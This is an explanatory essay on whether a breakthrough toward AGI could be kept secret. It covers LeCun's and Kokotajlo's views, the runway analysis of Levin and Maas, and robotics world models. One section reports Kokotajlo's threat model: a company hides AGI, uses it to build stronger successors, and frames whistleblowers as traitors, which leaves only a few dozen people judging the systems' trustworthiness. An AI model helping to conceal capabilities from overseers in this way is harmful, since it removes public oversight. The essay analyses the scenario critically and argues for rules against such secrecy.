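# Could a breakthrough toward AGI be kept secret? What the unsolved problems imply

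## The argument and what could be hidden

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build one. They train their strongest systems in private and largely decide for themselves when to disclose them. Researchers disagree about whether one organisation could reach AGI in secret. Some think the remaining scientific problems are too many and too hard for any closed group to solve. Others think a well-funded company could build AGI and keep it secret for months.

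This dispute is mostly about large language models (LLMs). These neural networks learn to predict the next word of a text, and companies then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. People in the field call the most capable models of the day frontier models. A breakthrough here means a new method or result that removes an obstacle to AGI, rather than a finished system. The usual example is the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. Google researchers published it in 2017, years before anyone built a widely used chatbot on it.

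### What counts as AGI

How hard AGI would be to hide depends partly on how it is defined. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measures it on a scale from 0% to 100%, using the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts AI progress, sets a much higher bar in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, skill or job. Even the lower bar is demanding, because a system has to clear it in every area at once. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems tested in 2025 failed to do so. They knew a great deal but had serious gaps elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories.

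Both definitions cover only cognitive tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to a similar definition by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, because it seems to leave out physical tasks such as locomotion. The omission matters for secrecy because an organisation could train and test a purely cognitive system inside a data centre, whereas a system that must also drive a car or clear a dinner table needs machines and places to test them.

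Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist, dislikes the term AGI. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he argues that human intelligence is itself specialised (a cheap device can beat most people at chess), so matching it would not make a machine general. He has no doubt that machines will one day equal humans in every domain. But because the term is loosely defined, a company whose system meets one definition and fails another can deny having AGI without lying.

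### What a project might hide, and from whom

Talk of "secret AGI" runs together four things: an idea, a training run, a finished model's abilities, and the use of that model.

An idea is easy to keep secret at first, because it may exist only in the heads and notes of a few researchers, but a researcher who changes employer takes it along. A training run, the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns from data, requires chips, buildings and electricity, so outsiders may see the data centre without knowing what is running in it. The finished model is a set of files, and nobody can tell what the model can do by looking at them. Even the developer has to test it, and can keep the results secret. A company can also use a model for its own research before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Outsiders may still notice signs of this use, such as products that improve faster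 than the size of the staff would explain.

Companies already disclose some of these and withhold others. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, said its computer security capabilities made it too dangerous for general release, and gave roughly 50 partner organisations access. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* described the arrangement and raised the possibility that "most dangerous" had become a way of advertising "most powerful". Anthropic withheld the model from the public but did not conceal its existence, which it had some commercial reason to publicise.

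Later in the year, the press reported on the withheld models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who saw a widening gap between the power of these systems and human control over them. According to Daily Sabah's summary of that reporting, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, people inside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, and an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Whether or not that proof holds up, outsiders in November 2026 knew that such models existed and had some idea of what they were good at, but could not test them.

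It also matters who is hiding. A hidden lab is a project whose existence, or whose true level of progress, outsiders do not know, and that description fits three quite different organisations:

- A known company that conceals its latest progress. It already has the chips, the staff and an innocent explanation for its data centres, so it only has to hide how far it has got.
- A secret state programme. A government can classify work and punish people who talk, but it still has to find the researchers and the hardware. LeCun said in 2024 that government and military organisations were far behind industry in this field.
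- A small unknown lab. It hides its very existence, and it has the least to work with.

The categories can overlap. Kokotajlo expects a company's leaders to bring in a few people from the executive branch of the US government, partly so that the president will regard any whistleblower as a traitor.

Secrecy also depends on whom a project is hidden from and for how long, and calling a project "secret" without saying from whom is misleading. Kokotajlo's example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Its leaders worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, and they succeeded, but they failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. He expects something similar with AGI, with the Chinese government finding out what is going on while the American public does not.

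### The argument against a secret AGI

The case against a hidden lab has three premises:

1. Several hard problems still stand between present AI systems and AGI.
2. Solving them takes broad research, over many years and across several disciplines.
3. One hidden lab cannot do such research unnoticed and unmatched.

Therefore AGI will not appear from a secret lab.

LeCun gave a well-known version of the argument in March 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he names four abilities that he considers essential to intelligence and that he thinks LLMs have only in a primitive form or not at all: understanding the physical world, remembering things persistently, reasoning, and planning. He says AGI is "not going to be an event" in which somebody discovers the secret and switches on a machine. In his view, researchers will have to develop systems that learn from video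 how the world works, systems with a large memory, and systems that reason and plan at several levels of detail. Each of these will take a good while, and getting them to work together is a further problem. He thinks all of this will take "at least a decade and probably much more", because he expects difficulties that nobody has yet run into.

LeCun thinks there will be machines about as clever as a cat along the way, then cleverer ones, and that many different groups will be building them. The number of groups matters most to the argument against secrecy. Gradual progress alone does not rule out a secret, since a company can advance in small steps privately and let outsiders see one large jump at the end. On LeCun's account, this would not happen because no single group has all the steps. In the 2026 conversation he says that nobody has a monopoly on good ideas, that a problem this hard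 needs the entire scientific community, and that the idea of ten people solving it in secret belongs in bad science fiction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, shares enough of this view of the problem to have called for a "CERN for AI", an international research centre modelled on the physics laboratory.

LeCun adds that if someone can solve a problem in secret, it was probably not very difficult. This argument is weak because it would let him dismiss any problem solved in secret as easy, so no evidence could count against his claim.

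The premises need to be tested separately. Whether hard problems remain depends on how well current systems act in the physical world, stay on course through long tasks and predict the effects of actions. LeCun still argues that such problems remain. Fortune (2026) reported that he said at Davos in January 2026 that training on text alone would never lead to human-level intelligence. Hassabis, whose company has every reason to be optimistic, still put AGI five to ten years away. LeCun made much the same case in New Delhi, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit*. But his 2024 remark that LLMs "can't really reason" is hard to reconcile with models that help to prove hundreds of theorems.

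His position in 2026 is more careful, and he now directs the complaint at "pure" LLMs. He grants that many current systems add a kind of search, in which the model produces many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. He also notes that a computer can check a proof or run a program, and such a system can learn from the results. On that reading, success in mathematics is little evidence of how well a system would do in a kitchen or a hospital ward, where there is no automatic check.

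The premise about broad research also raises the questions of how far each problem divides into parts that separate groups can work on, and how much talent, money and computing power one organisation can gather. LeCun's version of the argument leaves a gap. Even if AGI requires the work of thousands of people in a dozen fields, they need not all work for the lab that achieves it. A closed group can read everything that open groups publish, publish nothing itself, and add the last step in private. To rule this out, LeCun's argument would have to show that the last step is as large as the earlier ones, or that other groups would take it at about the same time.

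The phrase "unnoticed and unmatched" in the third premise combines two claims. The evidence on whether a lab could go unnoticed comes from how earlier secret projects were discovered and what AI companies manage to keep secret today. The evidence on whether it could go unmatched comes from how soon rivals have caught up with past advances. A lab might manage only one of these. For example, its rivals could be a few weeks behind it while the public had no idea that any of them had come so far. AI systems that do research themselves could weaken both the second and third premises, because they would let a small staff do what now takes a large one.

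### The reply: a known company that says nothing

Kokotajlo argues that by default the existence of AGI will be a closely guarded secret for some months. He has in mind a leading AI company rather than an unknown laboratory. The company would carry on with its ordinary business while only a few internal teams, the leadership and the security staff knew what its newest system could do.

Kokotajlo says companies already have capabilities for a while before announcing them, by his guess three to nine months, and he expects this gap to grow. He predicts that companies will tighten security and compartmentalize their staff. Because an AGI can do much of the research itself, fewer people will need to know than in earlier secret projects at technology companies. He expects leaders to have reasons to stay silent, too. They will fear a public backlash, will not want competitors to race harder, and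 may privately worry about being shut down or slowed. Meanwhile, they will use the system to automate their research and build stronger systems. Kokotajlo thinks this would be dangerous, since only a few dozen people would be judging whether the new systems were trustworthy, and he wrote the post to argue for rules that would make such secrecy impossible.

Kokotajlo bases this forecast on incentives. The ones he lists are real, but a company that needs investors, customers and recruits also has reasons to show what it can do, as the Mythos announcement suggests. Whether a company stays silent probably depends on how much it still needs those people once its AI systems do most of its research. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the secret would not hold if training an AGI required something inherently hard to conceal, such as learning continuously from millions of customers, but he does not expect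 this for an AGI built in the next few years.

### Where the two actually disagree

LeCun and Kokotajlo contradict each other less than they seem to. LeCun denies that one party will suddenly discover how to build AGI while everyone else is far behind. Kokotajlo expects a known company to stay silent, for a time, about what it has built. Both could be right if three or four companies approached AGI gradually and at roughly the same pace, each announcing its progress about half a year late. No company would make the sudden discovery LeCun ridicules, but for a time almost nobody would know that AGI existed.

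LeCun and Kokotajlo disagree about what kind of problem AGI is. LeCun accepts that companies often don't publish work close to a product, and that this can be sensible. His argument is about basic science, and he insists that AGI is still basic science because it needs a few conceptual breakthroughs that scaling up existing methods will not supply. Kokotajlo thinks there is a good chance that a company will train AGI before 2030, which leaves little room for decades of open research. If he is right, AGI is largely the kind of near-product work that LeCun himself expects companies to keep secret.

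LeCun and Kokotajlo also disagree about how much a few months of secrecy would matter. LeCun holds that breakthroughs spread fast, so a delay that short would change little. In Kokotajlo's account, the company would use the time to have its system build better successors, and by the time outsiders heard of the first AGI, the company might already be using a much stronger one.

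## How the structure of a research problem decides who can solve it

Some very hard research problems can be solved with a large budget, while others wait years for one person's insight and money does almost nothing to help, so difficulty alone does not determine who can solve a problem. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) used this difference to ask how anyone could tell when AGI had come within reach of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. By AGI they meant a system at least at human level in every cognitive domain. They were thinking of governments, but their analysis also helps in working out what kind of hidden lab, if any, could reach AGI first.

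### Surface area and the runway

Levin and Maas describe a research problem by its surface area, meaning how far it can be split into parts that many people can work on at once. A problem with a small surface area may need a series of theoretical insights, each of which depends on the one before. Hiring hundreds more PhDs does little to speed this up. When the surface area is large, researchers already have a list of well-defined sub-problems to divide among separate teams, so more money brings faster progress.

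Their example is the atomic bomb. Even if the US government had spent 40% of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody discovered nuclear fission until the end of 1938, so officials in 1932 would not have known what to pay for. By 1942 physicists had reduced building the bomb to engineering jobs, such as enriching uranium, working the metals and shaping the explosive charges, and a huge budget could speed up all of them at once.

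Levin and Maas call this later stage the runway. The theory is settled enough that a massively funded project could finish within a few years, loosely between three and a half (the Manhattan Project) and eight (the Apollo moon programme). At its peak, each programme took about 0.4% of US GDP, which was roughly $80 billion a year when Levin and Maas were writing. The ITER fusion reactor, by comparison, was costing several countries together just under $2 billion a year. They concluded that such a project would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector".

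Governments' willingness to share research also depends on whether more funding could produce AGI. As long as no amount of money can buy it, they lose little by cooperating and publishing. Once a government believes that a well-funded sprint would work, it has to assume that its rivals can sprint too, and it may start at once for fear of coming second. The pressure for secrecy could therefore arise quite suddenly.

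### Three scenarios for a hidden lab

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AGI research was most likely still "approaching the runway". By this they meant that important ideas were missing, perhaps including some that nobody had imagined, and that no one had a plan engineers could follow. In that situation, a rich secret lab does not know what to spend its money on, and a small one needs its few people to have several insights in a row before anyone else does.

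Between 1983 and 1993, the US military's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on a programme aimed at something like AGI, with a very primitive idea of what that would involve. A secret project is more likely to make the same mistake, because fewer outsiders can point it out.

A second possibility is that the field is already on the runway. In Levin and Maas's version, this means that researchers have made the essential discoveries and AGI needs only bigger models, more data and more computing power. This favours a large, wealthy organisation, because a small secret team would not have enough chips. Computing can be spread over many places, and a government could secretly fund private companies, so the project would not need a remote site like Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project gathered its scientists. Levin and Maas doubted that any state had begun such a project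 by 2020, because they would have expected persistent rumours. Kokotajlo's forecast, in which a known company trains AGI before 2030 and keeps quiet about it, assumes something close to a runway.

AGI might also arrive with no lead-up. Computers and software might already be good enough that a single idea, costing almost nothing to implement, would complete the work. That idea could come from mathematics or neuroscience as easily as from computer science. This is the best case for a small secret team, which would not need to make unusual purchases or recruit anyone.

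Even so, the team would need access to the systems its idea would make more capable. Researchers at a leading AI company have that access. Anyone else would have to rent computing power or start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and hope the idea works there too.

Levin and Maas think a keystone idea is unlikely to be enough, because the precedents they consider most comparable all took large-scale engineering: the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, the Large Hadron Collider and the LIGO gravitational-wave detector. This is weak evidence, since they chose from among the most famous big projects, which naturally needed a lot of engineering. They could just as easily have listed important advances made by two or three people with cheap equipment. A better reason for doubt is that a keystone idea only works if everything else is already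 in place, which Levin and Maas admit nobody could establish in advance.

### How much ten times the effort buys

The more of a research programme that has to be done in sequence, the less extra effort can speed it up. Suppose AGI would take ten years at the field's present level of effort, and 30% of the work is strictly sequential, meaning each step must wait for the last one regardless of the budget. The remaining seven years of work can be divided freely. Ten times the effort cuts those seven years to 0.7, so the whole programme takes 3.7 years. If 80% of the work is sequential, the same effort shortens only the other two years, and the programme still takes 8.2 years.

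If a share *s* of the work is sequential and the rest gets *k* times today's effort, the programme takes 10 × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) years. Computer engineers use the same formula, Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program runs on many processors.

| Effort on the divisible part | 30% sequential | 80% sequential |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of today's | 73 years | 28 years |
| Today's | 10 years | 10 years |
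| Ten times today's | 3.7 years | 8.2 years |
| A hundred times today's | 3.1 years | 8.0 years |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much of AGI research is sequential. The top row roughly describes a small hidden lab that has to do everything itself. Such a lab is hopelessly slow in both cases, but it falls much less far behind its rivals when most of the work is sequential, because their extra staff then help them little. It can do better than the table suggests by taking the divisible part from other groups' publications and putting its own people on the sequential part. It would then need about eight years, like everybody else, if its few researchers are as quick at each step as the best people outside.

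A small lab can therefore compete with richer ones on a sequential problem, but it has to keep its secret for most of a decade. A rich lab can finish a divisible problem in under four years, but with far more people who might leak the secret.

The argument against a secret AGI starts from the claim that hard problems remain, but problems can be hard in different ways. An extremely hard problem may still need only one idea, which a handful of people could have in private. Or it may be like building the atomic bomb in 1942, which a closed project with enough money could do. Difficulty makes a secret breakthrough less likely mainly when many ideas are missing, they depend on one another, and they are likely to occur to people in different places. LeCun believes AGI is like this, but he has to argue for that separately from the claim that hard problems remain.

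### The signals in 2026

Levin and Maas suggest six signs that a runway is near:

- Researchers have a list of sub-problems that would add up to AGI.
- They know how performance grows with computing power, data and training time.
- Progress depends more on capital than on rare talent.
- There are several ways around each obstacle.
- Experiments give quick results.
- Well-informed labs and governments behave as if the runway has been reached.

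In 2020 they relied mostly on behaviour, which outsiders can partly observe even when the research is secret.

Levin and Maas's clearest evidence was funding. No AI lab at the time had multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies each had research budgets of more than $10 billion a year. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI, spread over several years. Levin and Maas reasoned that if anyone could have made a convincing case that AGI was within reach of a short, intense effort, Silicon Valley would have been spending far more on it.

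A project on the scale of the Manhattan Project no longer needs a government to pay for it. At the end of October 2026, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned for the year at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in their January plans. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gave the same range. Without adjusting for inflation, this is about nine times the $80 billion a year that Levin and Maas wrongly thought only a few wealthy states could afford to spend on a sprint.

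The spending is much weaker evidence that AGI is close. Most of it goes into data centres, for which the companies have ordinary customers. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in the third quarter and that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had grown by 48%. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. A company that didn't believe in AGI could still build these data centres to rent out chips and sell today's AI products. The spending totals also don't show how much of the new capacity goes to research.

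Still, at least one company, Amazon, is spending more than its business brings in. Its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, so its managers must expect AI to earn far more than it does now, though they could be as mistaken as DARPA was.

The size of the total also matters for secrecy. One per cent of it is more than $7 billion, a larger annual budget than any AI lab had in 2020. A secret project of that size would have stood out then, but today it could go unnoticed within one company's building programme.

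What the labs say about AGI has also changed. In 2020 almost none of them claimed to know how to build it, and even OpenAI avoided strong claims. By January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", as quoted in an industry report by the investment firm Bond. Others are more guarded. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that Hassabis told Google's 2026 developer conference that AGI was possible within five years. It also reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that systems still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

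Taken literally, Altman's statement describes a clear path ahead, unlike Vinyals's. Vinyals is probably the more reliable source, because he was pointing out a weakness in his own product, while Altman runs a company that constantly needs to raise money.

Levin and Maas would look for signs that a state is pursuing AGI, such as a sudden nationalist turn in AI policy or opaque public funding of partnerships with companies. But a government that wants AGI can now rely on data centres that private investors are already paying for, so the lack of a visible state megaproject would be weaker evidence than in 2020 that no state is pursuing it.

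Feedback is quick in mathematics and programming, so a lab with more chips can try more ideas there. Levin and Maas warn that long, real-time training in the physical world limits how fast a project can move, whatever its budget. Some parts of AGI may therefore be on the runway, where more resources would bring rapid progress, while others are not. A closed lab could be years ahead in mathematics and programming without a similar lead in robotics.

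### What experts think is missing

A runway requires a list of what remains to be done, and several groups have tried to write one. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, including Marcus and several other well-known researchers, is the most detailed. It divides intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% in total and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

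The barriers they name are abstract reasoning, spatial memory, hallucination (stating false things as fact), continual learning, and world models (learned models that predict what will happen next, including after the system's own actions). In October 2025 they thought it unlikely that any system would reach 100% within a year. The scores are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5. Abstract reasoning looks like less of a barrier after the recent proofs.

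The ten abilities are a set of tests, and passing them might not be enough. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition leaves out autonomous agency, the ability to pursue goals without being told each step. The definition also doesn't settle whether a system may wait for a prompt before showing what it can do. Levin and Maas wanted a goal about as clear as exploding a bomb or landing on the moon, and AGI research still doesn't have one.

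Francesca Rossi, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, led a panel of 24 experienced researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and had no structured memory of past events. It also found significant gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the real world.

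AAAI also surveyed 475 people. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of them thought scaling up LLMs was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. The question was about current AI approaches in general, which makes the answer more pessimistic than the headline suggests. However, respondents could choose which topics to answer. AAAI (2025) points out that only 31% took the questions on AI with a physical body, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. Respondents also answered before most of the models of 2025 and 2026 existed.

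If the 76% are right, AGI will take more than additional computing power. But the survey doesn't show how many discoveries are missing. A researcher who thinks five are missing and one who thinks only one is missing would both have answered "unlikely", and these two situations have opposite implications for a small secret team.

The one item on all the lists is continual learning or lasting memory. It appears in Vinyals's remark and in the list LeCun gave in a talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribed. *A Definition of AGI* suggests that a memory system might be a module that attaches to a model and keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience. If something that simple worked, it would be close to a keystone idea, and a few people could develop it on an existing model without attracting attention. If lasting memory requires a new kind of network trained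 from scratch at full scale, only a lab with a great many chips could finish the work. Nobody outside the labs knows which is true, and perhaps nobody inside them does.

### Joining the parts together

Even if researchers developed every missing ability, someone would still have to combine them. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that researchers already had many of the basic techniques for memory, but that getting them to work together in a full system was "another story". He also said no when Fridman asked whether he could imagine a breakthrough followed by an effort like the Manhattan Project.

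If LeCun is right about this, the first of Levin and Maas's signs is missing, because sub-problems solved separately by different teams would not add up to AGI. Hendrycks and his co-authors also stress that abilities depend on one another. Understanding a film, for example, requires hearing, vision and working memory at the same time.

Their own scores suggest that joining the parts is sometimes easier than LeCun expects. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten abilities improved within a single product, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and hearing. The other three (storing memories, retrieving them accurately and working quickly) did not improve. Two models from one company are a small sample, but they suggest that many abilities can improve together as a company develops its general-purpose model, while a few need something else.

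AAAI's chapter on AI with a physical body is also hopeful. It suggests that researchers may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks for human-level performance, and that the main difficulty is coping with the real world.

A single missing part can matter a great deal. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as sufficient ability in every area, so strength in one does not fully make up for failure in another. *A Definition of AGI* adds up ten scores, but a simple way to reflect this requirement is to multiply them and take the tenth root. GPT-5's 57% then becomes zero, because its score for storing memories is zero.

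Suppose a company's model has full marks for nine abilities and zero for the tenth. Its overall score is 90% if the marks are added and zero if they are multiplied, and solving the last problem raises it to 100% either way. The model's actual usefulness must be somewhere in between, since a model with no lasting memory can still do valuable work. But the example shows that solving the last problem in private could add most of the model's practical value.

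The work of combining the parts is also hard to share between organisations. A team that wants to know whether a new memory system interferes with planning needs the whole model, and probably has to retrain it several times. A company that owns a frontier model can do this in secret, but a network of university labs, the sort of open community LeCun trusts to find the missing ideas, would struggle to do it at all.

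## Embodied cognition and learning to act in the physical world

The argument that a breakthrough toward AGI couldn't be kept secret is strongest for physical skill, because robots and their test sites are harder to hide than work inside a data centre. How much this matters depends on whether AGI needs physical skill.

### Does intelligence need a body?

Embodied cognition is the thesis that thinking depends on having a body and acting in the world. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued for a strong version of it in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Most AI programs of the time reasoned about descriptions of the world written by programmers, and Brooks thought the programmers were doing the hard part themselves. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and react to their surroundings, and very little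 time after that to add language and expert knowledge. He inferred that the later abilities must be fairly simple once the earlier ones exist.

Brooks built robots in which simple layers of control connected sensors to motors, with no central model of the world. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could see. The robot didn't need a stored map because it could always sense its surroundings again.

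Hans Moravec, another roboticist, had observed in 1988 that computers could more easily match an adult at checkers than a one-year-old at seeing and moving, which is now called Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, argues that machines can learn little about physical skills from the web, because people cannot put these skills into words and nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan. On this account, the paradox is mostly due to a shortage of data, which a rich lab could pay to fix.

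Large language models are a serious problem for the strong thesis. Brooks concedes in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that they became fluent without the real-world experience that everyone had thought necessary. A defender could reply that people with bodies wrote the text the models were trained on, so the models learn from that experience indirectly. But in that case a hidden lab can train its models on the same experience by downloading the same text.

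Two weaker claims remain. One is that AGI must have physical skill, such as the ability to wash a pan. The other is that it must understand the physical world well enough to predict what will happen if the pan tips over, whether or not it can hold one. Definitions of AGI that cover only cognitive work don't require the skill, but they still seem to require the understanding, because engineering is largely cognitive work and someone who didn't know how objects behave would do it badly. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun called present systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

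### From camera images to motor commands

Most robotics companies now use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. Google introduced the approach in July 2023 with RT-2. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coke on a counter beside framed photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The robot did so even though she wasn't in its robot data, because the model had learned her face from the web and only needed the robot data to learn how to move.

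Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* is an advanced example of this method. The model has about 5 billion parameters, most of which come from Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model that handles images and text (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). A smaller network turns Gemma's representation of the scene into movement. The full model receives up to four camera views, a few seconds of history and the positions of the robot's joints. It then plans 50 small steps at a time, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps before the model plans again from the latest camera views.

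Developers usually train such models on good demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. Ai and colleagues also used failed attempts, recordings of earlier models at work and videos of people. They labelled each robot recording with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When they run the model, they always ask it for quality 5 and no mistakes, so it can learn from clumsy examples without copying them. When they left the labels out of training, the model did worse on every task in that comparison.

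Without extra training, π0.7 matched specialist models that the company had trained separately to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes, and it was faster at the laundry and the boxes. It also folded a T-shirt with a type of robot that had never handled laundry in training. That robot has longer, heavier arms and needs a different technique, but the model did about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts. It followed instructions of three to six steps in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had never seen. For some new tasks, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, a person first had to talk it through the steps.

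These are the developers' own tests, and the company chose most of the tasks. Other companies report similar progress. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) pairs a VLA with a second model that reasons about the next step, and the start-up Generalist AI has demonstrated a model, GEN-1.5, that learns new tasks from a few examples. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* advises readers to be very skeptical of such demonstrations and says robots' abilities still seem very limited.

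### Predicting before acting

LeCun prefers a different route, for which his company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion. He wants machines to learn a world model and use it to work out what to do. He told Manyika that the obvious way to learn one, predicting the next frames of a video, doesn't work well. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite, but nobody knows how to do that for every possible next image. For example, when a camera pans across a tree, the earlier frames don't show where each leaf will be.

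His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One neural network, the encoder, turns a video into a more abstract set of numbers. A second network, the predictor, receives part of the video in this form and predicts the numbers for the missing part. Because the encoder doesn't have to preserve everything, it can discard the leaves and keep the path of a thrown ball. But it could also produce the same numbers for every video, which would make the predictions perfect but useless, so designers have to add safeguards against this.

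LeCun's former colleagues at Meta built the best-known example. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of public video. They then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. This predictor also takes the arm's movements into account, so it can estimate how the scene would look after a given movement. The robot uses it to plan as follows:

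1. A person supplies a picture of the goal, and the encoder turns both this picture and the current camera image into numbers.
2. The program generates many random sequences of arm movements, and the predictor works out where each would lead.
3. The program scores each sequence by how far its predicted result is from the goal.
4. It keeps the best sequences, generates new ones similar to them, and repeats this several times.
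5. The arm makes only the first movement of the winning sequence. The camera then takes a new picture and the planning starts again.

The program looks for the movements *a* that minimise |*P*(*a*, *z*) − *g*|, where *z* is the present state, *g* is the goal and *P* is the predictor. The vertical bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers.

Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two labs that were not in the training data. In three tests of reaching for a point, the arm came within 4 centimetres each time. It could also pick up unfamiliar objects and put them somewhere else, but for this people gave it extra pictures of the object in the gripper and then near its destination, and fixed in advance how long it should spend on each stage. This in effect split the task into steps for it, which is the hard part of planning longer tasks.

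Robots running V-JEPA 2 can do far less than those running π0.7, but V-JEPA 2 needed very little robot data. If LeCun's method scaled up to skilled work, a hidden lab could manage with public video and a few robot arms. But LeCun told an audience at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path towards human intelligence.

### The dispute about touch

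In his 2025 essay, Brooks mainly argues against the idea that robots can learn to use their hands by watching people. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles and takes four times as long.

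Brooks's deeper argument is that speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded because they learned from data that engineers had first put into a suitable form, using what they knew about human hearing, sight and language. People had also been recording and transmitting sound, pictures and writing for a long time. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back, so Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. He expects the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

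The best reply to Brooks has come from Benjie Holson, his colleague at Robust.AI. In September 2025 Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, which Brooks used in the essay to show how much robots could not do. Holson expected the hardest to take a year or more. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months, using robots with no force sensors. Holson had assumed that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but the model learned to judge force from wrist-camera images of the knife bending and the bread squashing.

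Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data for most of these tasks. Its robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. A comparison model that had learned from images and text but had no earlier training on robots never succeeded. The robot could not do one of the tasks Brooks had singled out, hanging up a dress shirt with a sleeve inside out, because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

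Brooks wrote that visual data alone "can't possibly be enough" for dexterity. The results undermine that claim, because Holson chose several of the tasks to defeat robots that rely on sight. They barely weaken Brooks's forecast, since nobody would buy a robot that fails half the time. Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make these robots fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. Even so, he has cut his estimate of the wait for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

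If Brooks is right, any lab that wants robot hands as dexterous as human ones will have to invent new sensors and work out what to record with them. He thinks university groups have made the more promising start on this, which would favour open research. If the wrist cameras are enough, the remaining work is mostly gathering data, which is much easier with money.

### The data gap

LeCun often compares the roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of text used to train a large language model with about 15,000 hours of video, which is about as long as a four-year-old has been awake. At two megabytes a second, that much video contains about the same number of bytes (15,000 × 3,600 × 2 million). He concludes that text is a poor source of knowledge about the world. Counting bytes exaggerates the difference, because most of each video frame repeats the one before. Besides, V-JEPA 2 learned from more than 60 times as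 many hours of video and is still far less skilled than a four-year-old. Its designers may not have found the right method yet, or it may matter that a child can push things over and see what happens.

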